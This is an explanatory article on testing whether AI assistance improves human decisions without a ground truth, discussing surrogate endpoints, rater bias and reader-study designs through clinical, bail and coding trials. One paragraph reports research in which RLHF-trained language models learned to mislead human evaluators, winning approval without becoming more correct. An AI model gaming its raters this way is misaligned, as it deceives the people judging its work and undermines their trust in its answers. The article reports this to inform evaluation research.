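# How to test whether AI assistance improves decisions when there is no correct answer to check against

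## What does it mean to have no ground truth?

Ground truth is the correct answer for a case, obtained independently of the people and systems under test. A case is one patient, document or problem that somebody makes a decision about. Where ground truth exists, testing an AI assistant is fairly simple. Researchers have some people work with the assistant and others without it, then compare how many answers each group gets right. For example, a biopsy shows whether a tumour was malignant, so a study can compare how many malignant tumours radiologists catch with and without the assistant.

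In much of the work people now give to AI assistants, correct answers can't be counted. Doctors ask for treatment plans, scientists ask for comments on manuscripts, and judges look at risk scores before they set bail. These decisions can be good or bad, but there is no definitive way to tell which. Researchers then use a reference standard, which is whatever takes the place of ground truth in a study, such as a laboratory test or the verdict of an expert panel.

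Medical researchers had to evaluate diagnostic tests without a perfect standard long before language models existed. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on how to do this. It reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference standard that never errs, and describes two ways in which studies fall short of it. Sometimes a gold standard exists, but some patients don't receive it because it is expensive or invasive, or because they refuse. At other times, the only available standard makes mistakes, or the field has never agreed on one. A 2026 guidance paper, *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, warns that a flawed standard can cause a correct diagnosis to be recorded as false. For example, if the software steers a doctor to the right answer but the expert panel got that patient wrong, the doctor is marked wrong.

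Those methods mostly concern diseases that a patient either has or does not have. Decisions involve a wider range of questions, and the correct answer can be missing in four ways.

### Four ways in which the answer can be missing

Sometimes the truth exists but doctors measure it badly. Cardiologists want to know what share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber leaves it with each beat. There is one right figure for a given heart at a given moment, and they estimate it by tracing the chamber's outline on an ultrasound scan. Guidelines recommend repeating the measurement over several heartbeats, but busy clinics often settle for a single tracing or an estimate by eye. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), cardiologists read 3,495 scans for which a cardiologist had already recorded a figure in ordinary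 care. The new figure differed from the old one by 6 to 7 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in about half of the scans. Doctors start to consider an implanted defibrillator when the figure falls to around 35%, so a gap of that size can decide whether a patient is a candidate for one. If a study took the older reading as the truth and allowed a margin of 5 points, it would count about half of the new readings as wrong, regardless of which reading was right.

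Several treatment plans may be acceptable for the same patient. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a two-centimetre nodule found by chance in the upper lung of a hospital patient. An immediate biopsy makes sense if the patient is unlikely to come back. If the health system can reliably arrange a return visit, the biopsy can wait for an outpatient appointment. A patient who dreads invasive procedures might have a PET scan first, and one with a short life expectancy might only need repeat imaging. Even if a perfect scanner could show whether the nodule was cancer, the doctor would still have to weigh the patient's wishes and circumstances.

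A court's decision can prevent anyone from seeing the outcome needed to evaluate it. At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge either releases the arrested person on a signature or demands cash bail. If the person goes free, the court later learns whether they failed to appear or committed a new crime. If they stay in jail because they can't pay, nobody learns what they would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) encountered it in a trial, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, that showed the judge a computed risk score in randomly selected hearings. The judge demanded cash bail in about a quarter of the hearings. Those cases are unlikely to resemble the rest, since a judge has reasons for demanding bail.

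Finally, the outcome may come late or rarely. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an assistant based on a large language model in 16 Kenyan clinics. Of the 9,691 patients enrolled, six died. Death is clearly a bad outcome and can be counted, but six deaths are too few to show whether the assistant saved anyone. According to the paper, detecting a modest difference in events this rare could take more than 100,000 patients.

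The remedy depends on which of these problems a study has. More readings will narrow the uncertainty about a beating heart, but they won't make one of four defensible plans the only correct one. A single decision can also have several of these problems at once. When a judge denies bail, no one learns whether the defendant would have missed court if released. Even if that were known, people would disagree about how much risk of a missed court date justifies a night in jail.

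### From good text to better outcomes

A study's endpoint is the quantity it measures to decide whether the assistance worked. When ground truth is missing, researchers can choose among several endpoints, some much closer than others to the outcomes people care about. In radiology, Fryback and Thornbury set out six levels for judging a medical image in 1991, from lowest to highest: technical quality, accuracy, the doctor's thinking, the treatment, the patient's health, and the costs and benefits for society. According to the review *Beyond Accuracy*, they held that each level is necessary and none is sufficient alone. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) used an adapted version of these levels to sort papers about AI products on the European market. In the newer batch of 421 papers, 57% measured how accurate the software was by itself. Only about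 24% looked at any effect on doctors, patients or costs, a share that had barely changed in three years.

Four levels matter most for AI help with open-ended work. Below, a "reader" is a study participant who decides cases, and a "rater" is someone who scores the work.

1. How good does the AI's text look? Raters read it and score its apparent quality.
2. Did the reader's decision change? Researchers compare what readers decide with the AI and without it.
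3. Was the changed decision better? Someone has to judge the decision, by a reference standard or by expert opinion.
4. Did the outcome improve? Researchers follow the patient, the defendant or the project and see what happens.

A gain at one level does not always produce a gain at the next. Suppose a clinic gives its clinicians an assistant that comments on their plans for patients with a lasting cough, and researchers follow 1,000 visits. Expert raters call 900 of the 1,000 comments good, but in 800 of those 900 visits the clinician already intended to do what the comment recommends. In the other 100, good advice could change the decision, and the clinicians, who are in a hurry, take it in 40. They also take the advice in 10 of the 100 bad comments. So the assistant changes 50 decisions out of 1,000. Of these, 30 are better than before, 10 swap one reasonable drug for another, and 10 are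 worse.

Of the 30 patients with a better plan, 24 had a virus and would have recovered under either plan, four never buy the medicine, and two get well who otherwise would not have. Of the 10 with a worse plan, eight recover anyway and two become seriously ill. Despite its 90% rating, the assistant leaves the clinic's patients neither healthier nor sicker on balance.

The Kenyan trial shows this kind of loss between the advice and the decision. Agweyu and colleagues had an expert panel review 1,000 of the assistant's most urgent alerts, and the panel rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice in full in 195 cases, in part in 573 and not at all in 232. There is less evidence that better decisions led to better outcomes for patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied nearly 40,000 visits at clinics in the same network.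 In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, they reported fewer clinical errors with the assistant but no detectable difference in how many patients said they were not feeling better.

Studies often stop at the lower levels to save time and money, which is reasonable. They then rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measure that researchers expect to predict the outcome that matters. Researchers need evidence that it does predict that outcome.

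### Three questions that people confuse

A headline such as "AI outperforms doctors" may be based on a test of whether the AI's output is good, whether the AI does better than a person, or whether a person does better with the AI than without it. Only the last of these tests measures the effect of assistance.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) describe a trial in which GPT-4 outscored physicians, but giving them access to it made no detectable difference to their scores. They gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the physicians could use their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. One possible reason GPT-4 did better alone than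 the physicians did with it is that the researchers had refined the prompt for the model-only runs, while the physicians had to work out for themselves what to ask.

The trial took place in late 2023, so its scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Separately, a tool that performs well on its own may not help its user much, though this gap does not always appear. In the management trial that included the lung nodule, Goh and colleagues found that physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, against 35.7% for those without it and 43.7% for GPT-4 alone. (The journal version is *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*.) In the bail study, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the risk score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following the score alone would have done worse than the judge.

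So nobody can infer the value of assistance from the AI's performance. Sánchez (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a selective review of AI in clinical reasoning, and asks researchers to measure assisted and unassisted clinicians directly.

### The working vocabulary

Random allocation means that chance decides who works with the AI. Without it, the keenest clinicians might take up the tool first, and any better results could be due to them rather than the tool. Chance spreads such differences over both groups, including differences that nobody recorded. Researchers can allocate people or cases. Agweyu and colleagues allocated clinicians, 52 to the assistant and 51 to ordinary practice, because a clinician who had learned something from the assistant would still use it when treating the next patient without the assistant. The trial by He and colleagues allocated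 individual scans.

Blinding keeps people from knowing which work had the AI's help, so that their hopes or suspicions cannot bias their judgement. It is rarely complete. The Kenyan clinicians would have seen the alerts on their own screens, but their patients and the staff who later telephoned those patients did not know who had the assistant. Researchers can also test whether the blinding worked. In the heart trial, researchers asked cardiologists to guess whether software or a human sonographer had made the first tracing. The cardiologists guessed right for 32% of scans and wrong for 24%, and said they were unsure about the rest.

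A rubric is a written list of what earns points and how many, so that raters look for the same things. In the diagnostic trial, physicians earned points for each plausible diagnosis, for findings that supported or opposed it, for the final diagnosis and for sensible next steps. A rubric can allow several good answers, but whoever writes it is responsible for deciding in advance what counts as good. The management rubrics gave credit for reasonable answers and deducted nothing for wrong ones, so Goh and colleagues concede that physicians with GPT-4 may have scored higher merely by writing more.

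Adjudication is a set procedure that turns conflicting judgements into one verdict. For each possible treatment failure in the Kenyan trial, two physicians independently read a summary that left out which group the clinician belonged to. If they disagreed, they discussed the case, and if they still disagreed, a third physician decided. This procedure always produces a verdict, which serves as a reference standard but may be wrong even when the physicians all agree.

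Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which raters give the same case the same score. If it is low, a score depends heavily on who did the marking. Raters sometimes agree by chance, so researchers often report kappa, a statistic on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 in the diagnostic trial and 0.80 in the management trial, where it ranged from 0.58 on one case to 0.90 on another. Raters with a high kappa can still be wrong, since people with the same training can make the same mistake.

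A confidence interval gives a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the usual 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. In the diagnostic trial, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by an estimated 2 percentage points, with an interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. The interval includes zero, so the trial did not show a benefit, but it also did not rule out a gain of 6 or 7 points, which would have been well worth having. Readers of medical papers often take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference", which is a stronger claim than the interval supports.

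An odds ratio compares how often something happens in two groups by dividing one group's odds by the other's. The odds are the number of people who had the event divided by the number who did not. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the assistant and for 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not, so the raw ratio is slightly above 1. The published ratio is 0.77, which favours the assistant, because the analysis accounts for which clinic and which clinician each patient saw, and some clinics supplied far more patients to one group than to the other. The confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so it includes 1. For rare events like these, an odds ratio of 0.77 means roughly a 23% lower risk. For common events, an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in risk. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan in the notes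 were 1.71 times as high with the assistant, but this does not mean that such plans were 71% more common.

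## Why are high ratings not enough?

If a study ends once experts have scored the work, the score is a surrogate endpoint, meaning a substitute for the outcome itself. Medical researchers have long relied on surrogate endpoints. In statin trials, for instance, they have measured the thickness of the artery wall in the neck, which changes sooner than the number of heart attacks.

The statistician Ross Prentice worked out what a surrogate must do to deserve this trust. A paper on those trials, *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, lists his four conditions: the treatment must affect the outcome, the treatment must affect the surrogate, the outcome must depend on the surrogate, and the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. *Informed decision‐making* explains that these conditions are meant to ensure that a test for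 an effect on the surrogate is also a test for an effect on the outcome.

Applied to ratings, the final condition means that once you know how a piece of work scored, knowing whether an AI helped with it doesn't improve your prediction of the outcome. A treatment plan that scored 7 with the AI's help should do as well, on average, as one that scored 7 without it. A small calculation shows that AI help can raise ratings without improving outcomes, even when higher-rated plans tend to have better outcomes.

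### A worked example

Suppose a rating Q is the sum of the work's substance S and its presentation P. In unassisted work, S and P vary independently, and each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The outcome equals S, so presentation affects only the rating.

To predict outcomes from ratings, a researcher fits a straight line to the unassisted work. Its slope is the covariance of rating and outcome divided by the variance of the rating. The covariance is 1, because substance is all they have in common, and the variance of the rating is 1 + 1 = 2. The slope is therefore 0.5, so work rated one point higher has an outcome half a point better on average. The correlation is about 0.71, which most people who study ratings would consider high.

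Suppose an AI raises the presentation of every piece of work by 1 without changing the substance. Ratings rise by 1, so the slope predicts that outcomes will improve by 0.5, but they do not improve. The table shows the results for this AI and three others.

| What the AI changes | Change in rating | Predicted change in outcome | True change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation +1 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
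| Substance +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Both +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Presentation +2, substance −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.75 | −0.5 |

The prediction is right only when the AI improves substance and presentation by equal amounts. In the last row, the AI raises ratings but makes outcomes worse, a pattern statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

A researcher can detect the problem by comparing the outcomes of assisted and unassisted work with the same rating. If S and P both average zero in unassisted work, then unassisted work with a rating of 2 has an average outcome of 1. Assisted work with a rating of 2 would have scored 1 without the AI's polish, so its average outcome is 0.5. Collecting more unassisted work would not reveal the problem. Checking the correlation in the assisted work would not reveal it either, because the AI raised every rating by the same amount, which leaves the correlation at 0.71.

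Real ratings are unlikely to meet Prentice's condition exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Even meeting it would not prove that the surrogate causes the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the two can share a cause. For example, a conscientious doctor may write plans that score well and also phone patients to see how they are. Software that improves a careless doctor's written plans won't also get that doctor to phone patients.

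### What sways raters

The example matters in practice only if presentation affects ratings. Length is the easiest feature to test, but longer work often contains more, so a rater who prefers it may be right. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* reports a trial that separated length from content. The researchers took one review of each of ten conference papers and made a longer version with no new content, for example by repeating the summary in other sections and writing out the multiple-choice answers in full. They then asked 458 people who had reviewed other papers for the conference to judge the quality of the reviews. The evaluators tended to score the longer versions higher, which the researchers call "uselessly elongated review bias".

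In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people were more confident in an AI's answer when the explanation was longer or was worded more confidently. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding an explanation made people rely more on the AI's answers, both correct and incorrect.

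Citations can raise an answer's ratings even when they are irrelevant. In *Search Arena* (2025), people compared answers from AI systems that search the web. They tended to favor answers with citations that supported the text, with a coefficient of 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no influence. The coefficient for irrelevant citations was almost as high, at 0.27.

Raters who know the subject seem harder to impress. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) had researchers compare pairs of AI answers to questions about the scientific literature. Supporting citations again won votes (coefficient 0.155), but irrelevant or contradictory ones lost them (−0.154). Longer answers also won votes, but the coefficient was 0.141, compared with 0.33 in *Search Arena*. Expertise may not fully explain these differences, because *SciArena* also put all the answers into a uniform plain-text format, and the two groups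 asked different kinds of questions.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the *SciArena* comparisons. After adjusting for citations and for how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival, it found that length had no clear effect on which answer raters preferred. But length had a large effect in a second set of only 169 comparisons. The effect evidently varies across groups of raters and tasks, so researchers can't apply a standard correction taken from another study.

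The problem becomes worse if developers train a model on ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on questions and programming problems with known answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. In these tests, it raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were correct. In one version of the test, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The models were small, and the evaluators had only three minutes for a question about a long passage, so the figures are weak evidence of how careful experts would judge today's systems. But they show that training can improve presentation alone, as in the first row of the table.

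### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

A rater who reads a research proposal has to guess whether the idea will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, checked such guesses by having people carry out the ideas. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had judged ideas from an AI agent to be more novel than ideas from human researchers. All the ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models. The new study compares AI ideas with human ones rather than testing whether AI helps people come up with ideas, but the question in both cases is whether ratings predict how well an idea works.

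Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and let them choose topics they knew. They then assigned each researcher an idea at random, so nobody could choose the promising ones. Nineteen worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. The researchers had three months, spent an average of 103 hours each, and wrote a short paper on the results. They could adjust the details of the experiments but could not replace the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The average scores, out of 10, were as follows.

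| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone ran an experiment, and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The evidence that the human ideas ended up better is weaker. If each of the 181 reviews is treated as independent, the human ideas lead significantly on every measure except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, and when they are averaged into one score per project, the final differences could be due to chance.

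An idea's rating as a proposal also poorly predicted its rating as a finished project. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. With so few ideas, these correlations are imprecise, but they don't support using a proposal's rating in place of evaluating the finished project.

The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that whether they would was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results. They complained that a method barely beat a simple alternative, needed too much computing, or that the researchers had compared it only with weak rivals.

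Si and colleagues also considered whether poor execution had hurt the AI ideas. The people doing the work spent fewer hours on these ideas, 94 on average against 113 for the human ideas, but reviewers gave the two groups of projects nearly identical scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. In six projects, all based on AI ideas, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. This removed part of the original appeal in at least one case, where a reviewer of the proposal had admired the plan to consult native speakers. Leaving out all six projects did not change the conclusions.

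Even the second round consists of ratings. A reviewer who sees experimental results has more evidence than one who sees only a proposal, but nobody yet knows which of these projects will influence later research. The study also covers only ideas that one person can test in a few months.

### Developers who thought they were faster

People who use an AI can also misjudge its value. Speed is a useful test of this because it can be measured directly, unlike the quality of a decision. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided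 whether they could use AI for each task. Because they defined the tasks before the toss, splitting one job into several could not make AI appear to raise output.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also wrongly predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

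The same forecasts predicted fairly well which tasks would be long, correlating with actual time at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without. So a judgement can reflect differences between tasks and still be wrong about the direction of the AI's effect, much as the rating is in the worked example.

Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed. The developers reported their own times, but they did so task by task, which leaves less room for error than an overall impression at the end of a study.

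Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from 16 developers who knew large, mature projects very well. The tools have also changed. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. It estimated a 4% reduction for the newcomers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

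METR regards these estimates as unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI was likely to help most, and METR thinks the true saving is probably larger. Quoting the 19% slowdown as the effect of current tools would be a mistake.

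Relying on what users say instead would also be a mistake. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey. METR suspects that its staff had in mind the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured.

### When a rating can be trusted

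Outcomes are expensive to measure. Si and colleagues paid the people who carried out the ideas $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for an average project before computing costs, while a review cost $50. It makes sense to use ratings first and measure outcomes only for assistants that pass.

Ratings are also a good way to catch gross errors. In *SciArena*, researchers rejected both answers in 587 of 20,832 votes. When Zhao and colleagues examined a sample of failures, they found answers that avoided the question and answers that contradicted the papers they cited. An expert can spot faults like these without waiting for the outcome. Sometimes a rating is the only measure available, because the outcome will take decades or the decision prevents anyone from seeing it.

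A rating deserves more trust when the rater can check what matters and has time to do so. A rater with access to the source can check whether a citation supports a sentence, but even an expert cannot tell from a proposal whether a new method will beat the existing ones.

It also helps to make assisted and unassisted work look alike. In the worked example, if an editor puts all the work into the same format and style, ratings differ only because of substance, and the first AI in the table gains no advantage. Replacing the human raters with a language model would not achieve this, since LLM judges have their own biases. Even without such editing, if an assistant clearly improves the presentation but ratings stay flat, the substance has probably got worse.

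The best reason to trust ratings is evidence from earlier randomised studies in which assistants that raised ratings also improved outcomes. Studies that measure both are scarce, although researchers have done so in clinics in Kenya and Nigeria. Their results may not apply to a different assistant, because a measure that stands in for outcomes can be valid for one treatment but not for another. For example, a newer model could raise ratings by writing more persuasively, rather than in the way that researchers tested.

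## Who should get the AI, and how many readers and cases are needed?

Researchers can randomly assign AI assistance to readers, cases or whole clinics, whether the study measures ratings or outcomes. The choice determines what else could explain the result, and some designs need far more people than others.

### Giving the AI to half of the readers

The simplest design assigns each reader to work either with or without the AI for the whole study, as Goh and colleagues did in their diagnostic trial. Readers never see a case twice, so remembering it can't affect the result, and they never work without the AI after learning from it.

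The drawback is that readers differ in skill. If chance puts the three best doctors in the same group of ten, that group may do better even if the AI doesn't help. Larger groups even out such differences, but expert time is expensive. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculated how many readers a new study would need, using data on five radiologists who had looked for tears in the aorta, the body's main artery, on two kinds of MRI scan. If each radiologist read only one kind of scan, the study would need 20 radiologists for an 80% chance of detecting the chosen difference in accuracy. If every radiologist read both kinds, eight would be enough, with about the same number of patients.

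Readers can also ignore their allocation. Someone in the unassisted group may open a chatbot on their phone. If a third of the group does so and benefits as much as the assisted group, the study will show only two-thirds of the AI's true effect.

### Having every reader work both ways

In a crossover study, each reader works both with and without the AI, so researchers can compare readers with themselves. Readers usually judge the same cases twice, with a break called a washout in between. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists judged 658 cases this way, with a four-week washout. Each pathologist was randomly assigned to start with or without the AI.

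The break is meant to let readers forget the cases, but researchers rarely have much evidence on how long that takes. The radiotherapy study in *BAT-RM* (2026) used a four-week break because a pilot had found no significant recall of particular cases after two weeks. But the pilot had only three readers and 20 cases, so it could easily have missed some recall. Readers may also forget a routine scan sooner than a written case about a patient with an unusual story.

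Readers get used to the software and the task, so they may do better the second time with or without AI, however long the break between sessions. If half of them start with the AI and half without it, practice improves the results of both conditions equally. Researchers can also mix the conditions within a session. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), two radiologists read 100 brain scans, a random selection of which came with the AI's suggestions. About 40 days later, they read the scans again with the conditions swapped.

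Randomizing the order does not stop readers from retaining what the AI teaches them. If the AI teaches readers to look for a fracture they used to miss, those who started with the AI will keep looking for it when they work alone, and the AI's benefit will seem smaller than it is. Researchers can check for this by comparing the AI's effect in readers who started with it and readers who started without it. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, made this comparison in a study of 51 high-school students who looked for arthritis in knee X-rays. They found no sign of a carry-over, but a study this small could have missed a modest one.

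Readers also have to come back for later sessions. Baltay and colleagues enrolled 68 students, but 17 missed the second session because of illness or other commitments. If the readers who disliked the AI are the ones who drop out, the results will make it look better than it is.

Some researchers never give a reader the same case twice. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), each of 15 readers did nine different cases: three alone, three with a general-purpose model from DeepSeek and three with a specialised assistant. Three different readers did each case, one in each condition. This design needs no washout, but a comparison on any single case also reflects differences between the readers.

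### The head-scan study

A study of emergency head scans shows how much the order of unaided and AI-assisted reading can matter. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026) had 30 readers, made up of radiologists, emergency clinicians and radiographers, first read 150 scans alone. After a two-week break, they all read the same scans in a new random order with software that marks bleeding, fractures and other urgent findings.

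With the software, readers' sensitivity (the share of abnormal scans they caught) rose from 82.8% to 89.7%. They also raised more false alarms, so their specificity (the share of normal scans they correctly identified as normal) fell from 84.5% to 78.9%.

The main endpoint was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal scan more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting. The AUC did not change significantly. Novak and colleagues conclude that the software made readers more willing to call a scan abnormal, rather than better at telling abnormal scans from normal ones.

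Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how common abnormalities are. About two-thirds of the scans in the study were abnormal, because the researchers deliberately included many. If only 100 of 1,000 emergency patients had an abnormality, the same changes would mean catching about seven more abnormal scans and raising 50 more false alarms.

Since everyone read the scans alone first, the study can't separate the software's effect from the effect of practice. Readers averaged 192 seconds per scan alone and 173 with the software, but they might have been faster the second time even without it.

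The paper also calls its reference standard "ground truth", although it was the opinion of two neuroradiologists, with a third to settle disagreements.

Even a careful crossover does not protect a study from errors in its reference standard. In the knee study, Baltay and colleagues first marked the students' answers against the labels in a public collection of X-rays. By that standard, the AI raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a significant gain. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the same 50 images and considered 23 too uncertain to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The AI had learned from labels in the same public collection, so it may have copied their mistakes, and students who followed it would have received credit for wrong answers. The panel may also be wrong, since its members often disagreed before they discussed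 the images.

### Drafting alone and then revising

Readers can also decide a case alone, then see the AI's advice and revise their answer. Many people would use a second opinion this way, and researchers can record every decision the AI changed.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this way of working with one in which the AI goes first. They gave 70 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, the same ones Goh and colleagues used in the diagnostic trial. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case itself and then compare its analysis with the physician's. The researchers randomly assigned 43 physicians to answer before seeing the AI's analysis and 27 to see it first. Two physicians scored each answer without knowing where it came from.

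The physicians who answered first scored 75% on average before they saw the AI's advice and 82% after they revised. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The confidence interval for the 3-point difference in final scores ran from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it provides little evidence about smaller ones.

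Recording how physicians revise their answers can reveal harm that an average gain could hide. Everett and colleagues looked separately at the final diagnosis and proposed next steps, the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on. After physicians saw the AI's advice, scores for these parts rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

The design's weakness is that everyone gets a second look. A physician who rereads a case might improve the answer without any AI, and physicians who know that help is coming may put less effort into the first draft. The trial had no group that worked unassisted throughout and no group that revised without the AI. The latter would have measured the value of a second look. The 75% comes from the first drafts of the physicians who later saw the AI's advice.

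Two results make it less likely that this explains the whole gain. Unassisted physicians in the earlier trial, who expected no help, had a median score of 74%, close to the first drafts here. The physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 10 points higher than those first drafts, without writing a draft of their own.

The draft can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, and later checked 29 cases from each group. When the AI had received the physician's draft, its supposedly independent analysis included all of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had not, its analysis included everything on a physician's list in only 3%. An AI that repeats the reader's ideas is less useful as a second opinion. Researchers can prevent this by generating the AI's analysis before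 giving it the draft.

Participants don't always follow the procedure. Six physicians in the group that answered first sometimes left their answers out when they consulted the AI, or made similar mistakes. Everett and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, as is usual in trials, because removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. In that analysis, seeing the AI first saved 57 seconds per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Without those six physicians, the saving was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

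### Three designs in one experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tried several of these designs on one question. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays under four conditions, with or without an algorithm's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history.

- One group of 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw a patient twice.
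- Another 33 read all 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
- The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the algorithm and then again with it.

The researchers could then check each design for its usual problems. Radiologists in the repeated sessions moved towards the algorithm's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had only seen it in an earlier session. This suggests that a two-week gap was long enough for them to forget the predictions for these X-rays. Radiologists became faster, but no more accurate, as they got used to the software. So practice could plausibly explain the shorter reading times in the head-scan study, but it is less likely to explain the extra abnormalities that readers caught.

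Across the three designs, the algorithm's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The estimates were similar when the researchers used only each radiologist's first condition, which removes any effect of order. The clinical history did improve accuracy. The reference standard was the pooled opinion of five chest specialists, and the results held under other definitions of the standard.

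This lack of benefit is surprising because the algorithm alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they did pay attention to it. It helped them when its predictions were confident and harmed them when its predictions were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues think that radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own reading. If a radiologist notices a shadow on an X-ray and the algorithm flags the same shadow, that is closer to one piece of evidence than two. The algorithm dates from 2019, so the result is not a guide to current systems, but the agreement between designs is still useful for planning a study.

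### Allocating whole clinicians or clinics

In ordinary practice, researchers can't ask a doctor to treat the same patient twice. They can instead assign each clinician to work either with or without the AI, as in the Kenyan trial, so that no clinician carries lessons from the AI into unassisted work. Clinicians can still pass on what they have learned to colleagues in the other group, so researchers can assign whole clinics to avoid this.

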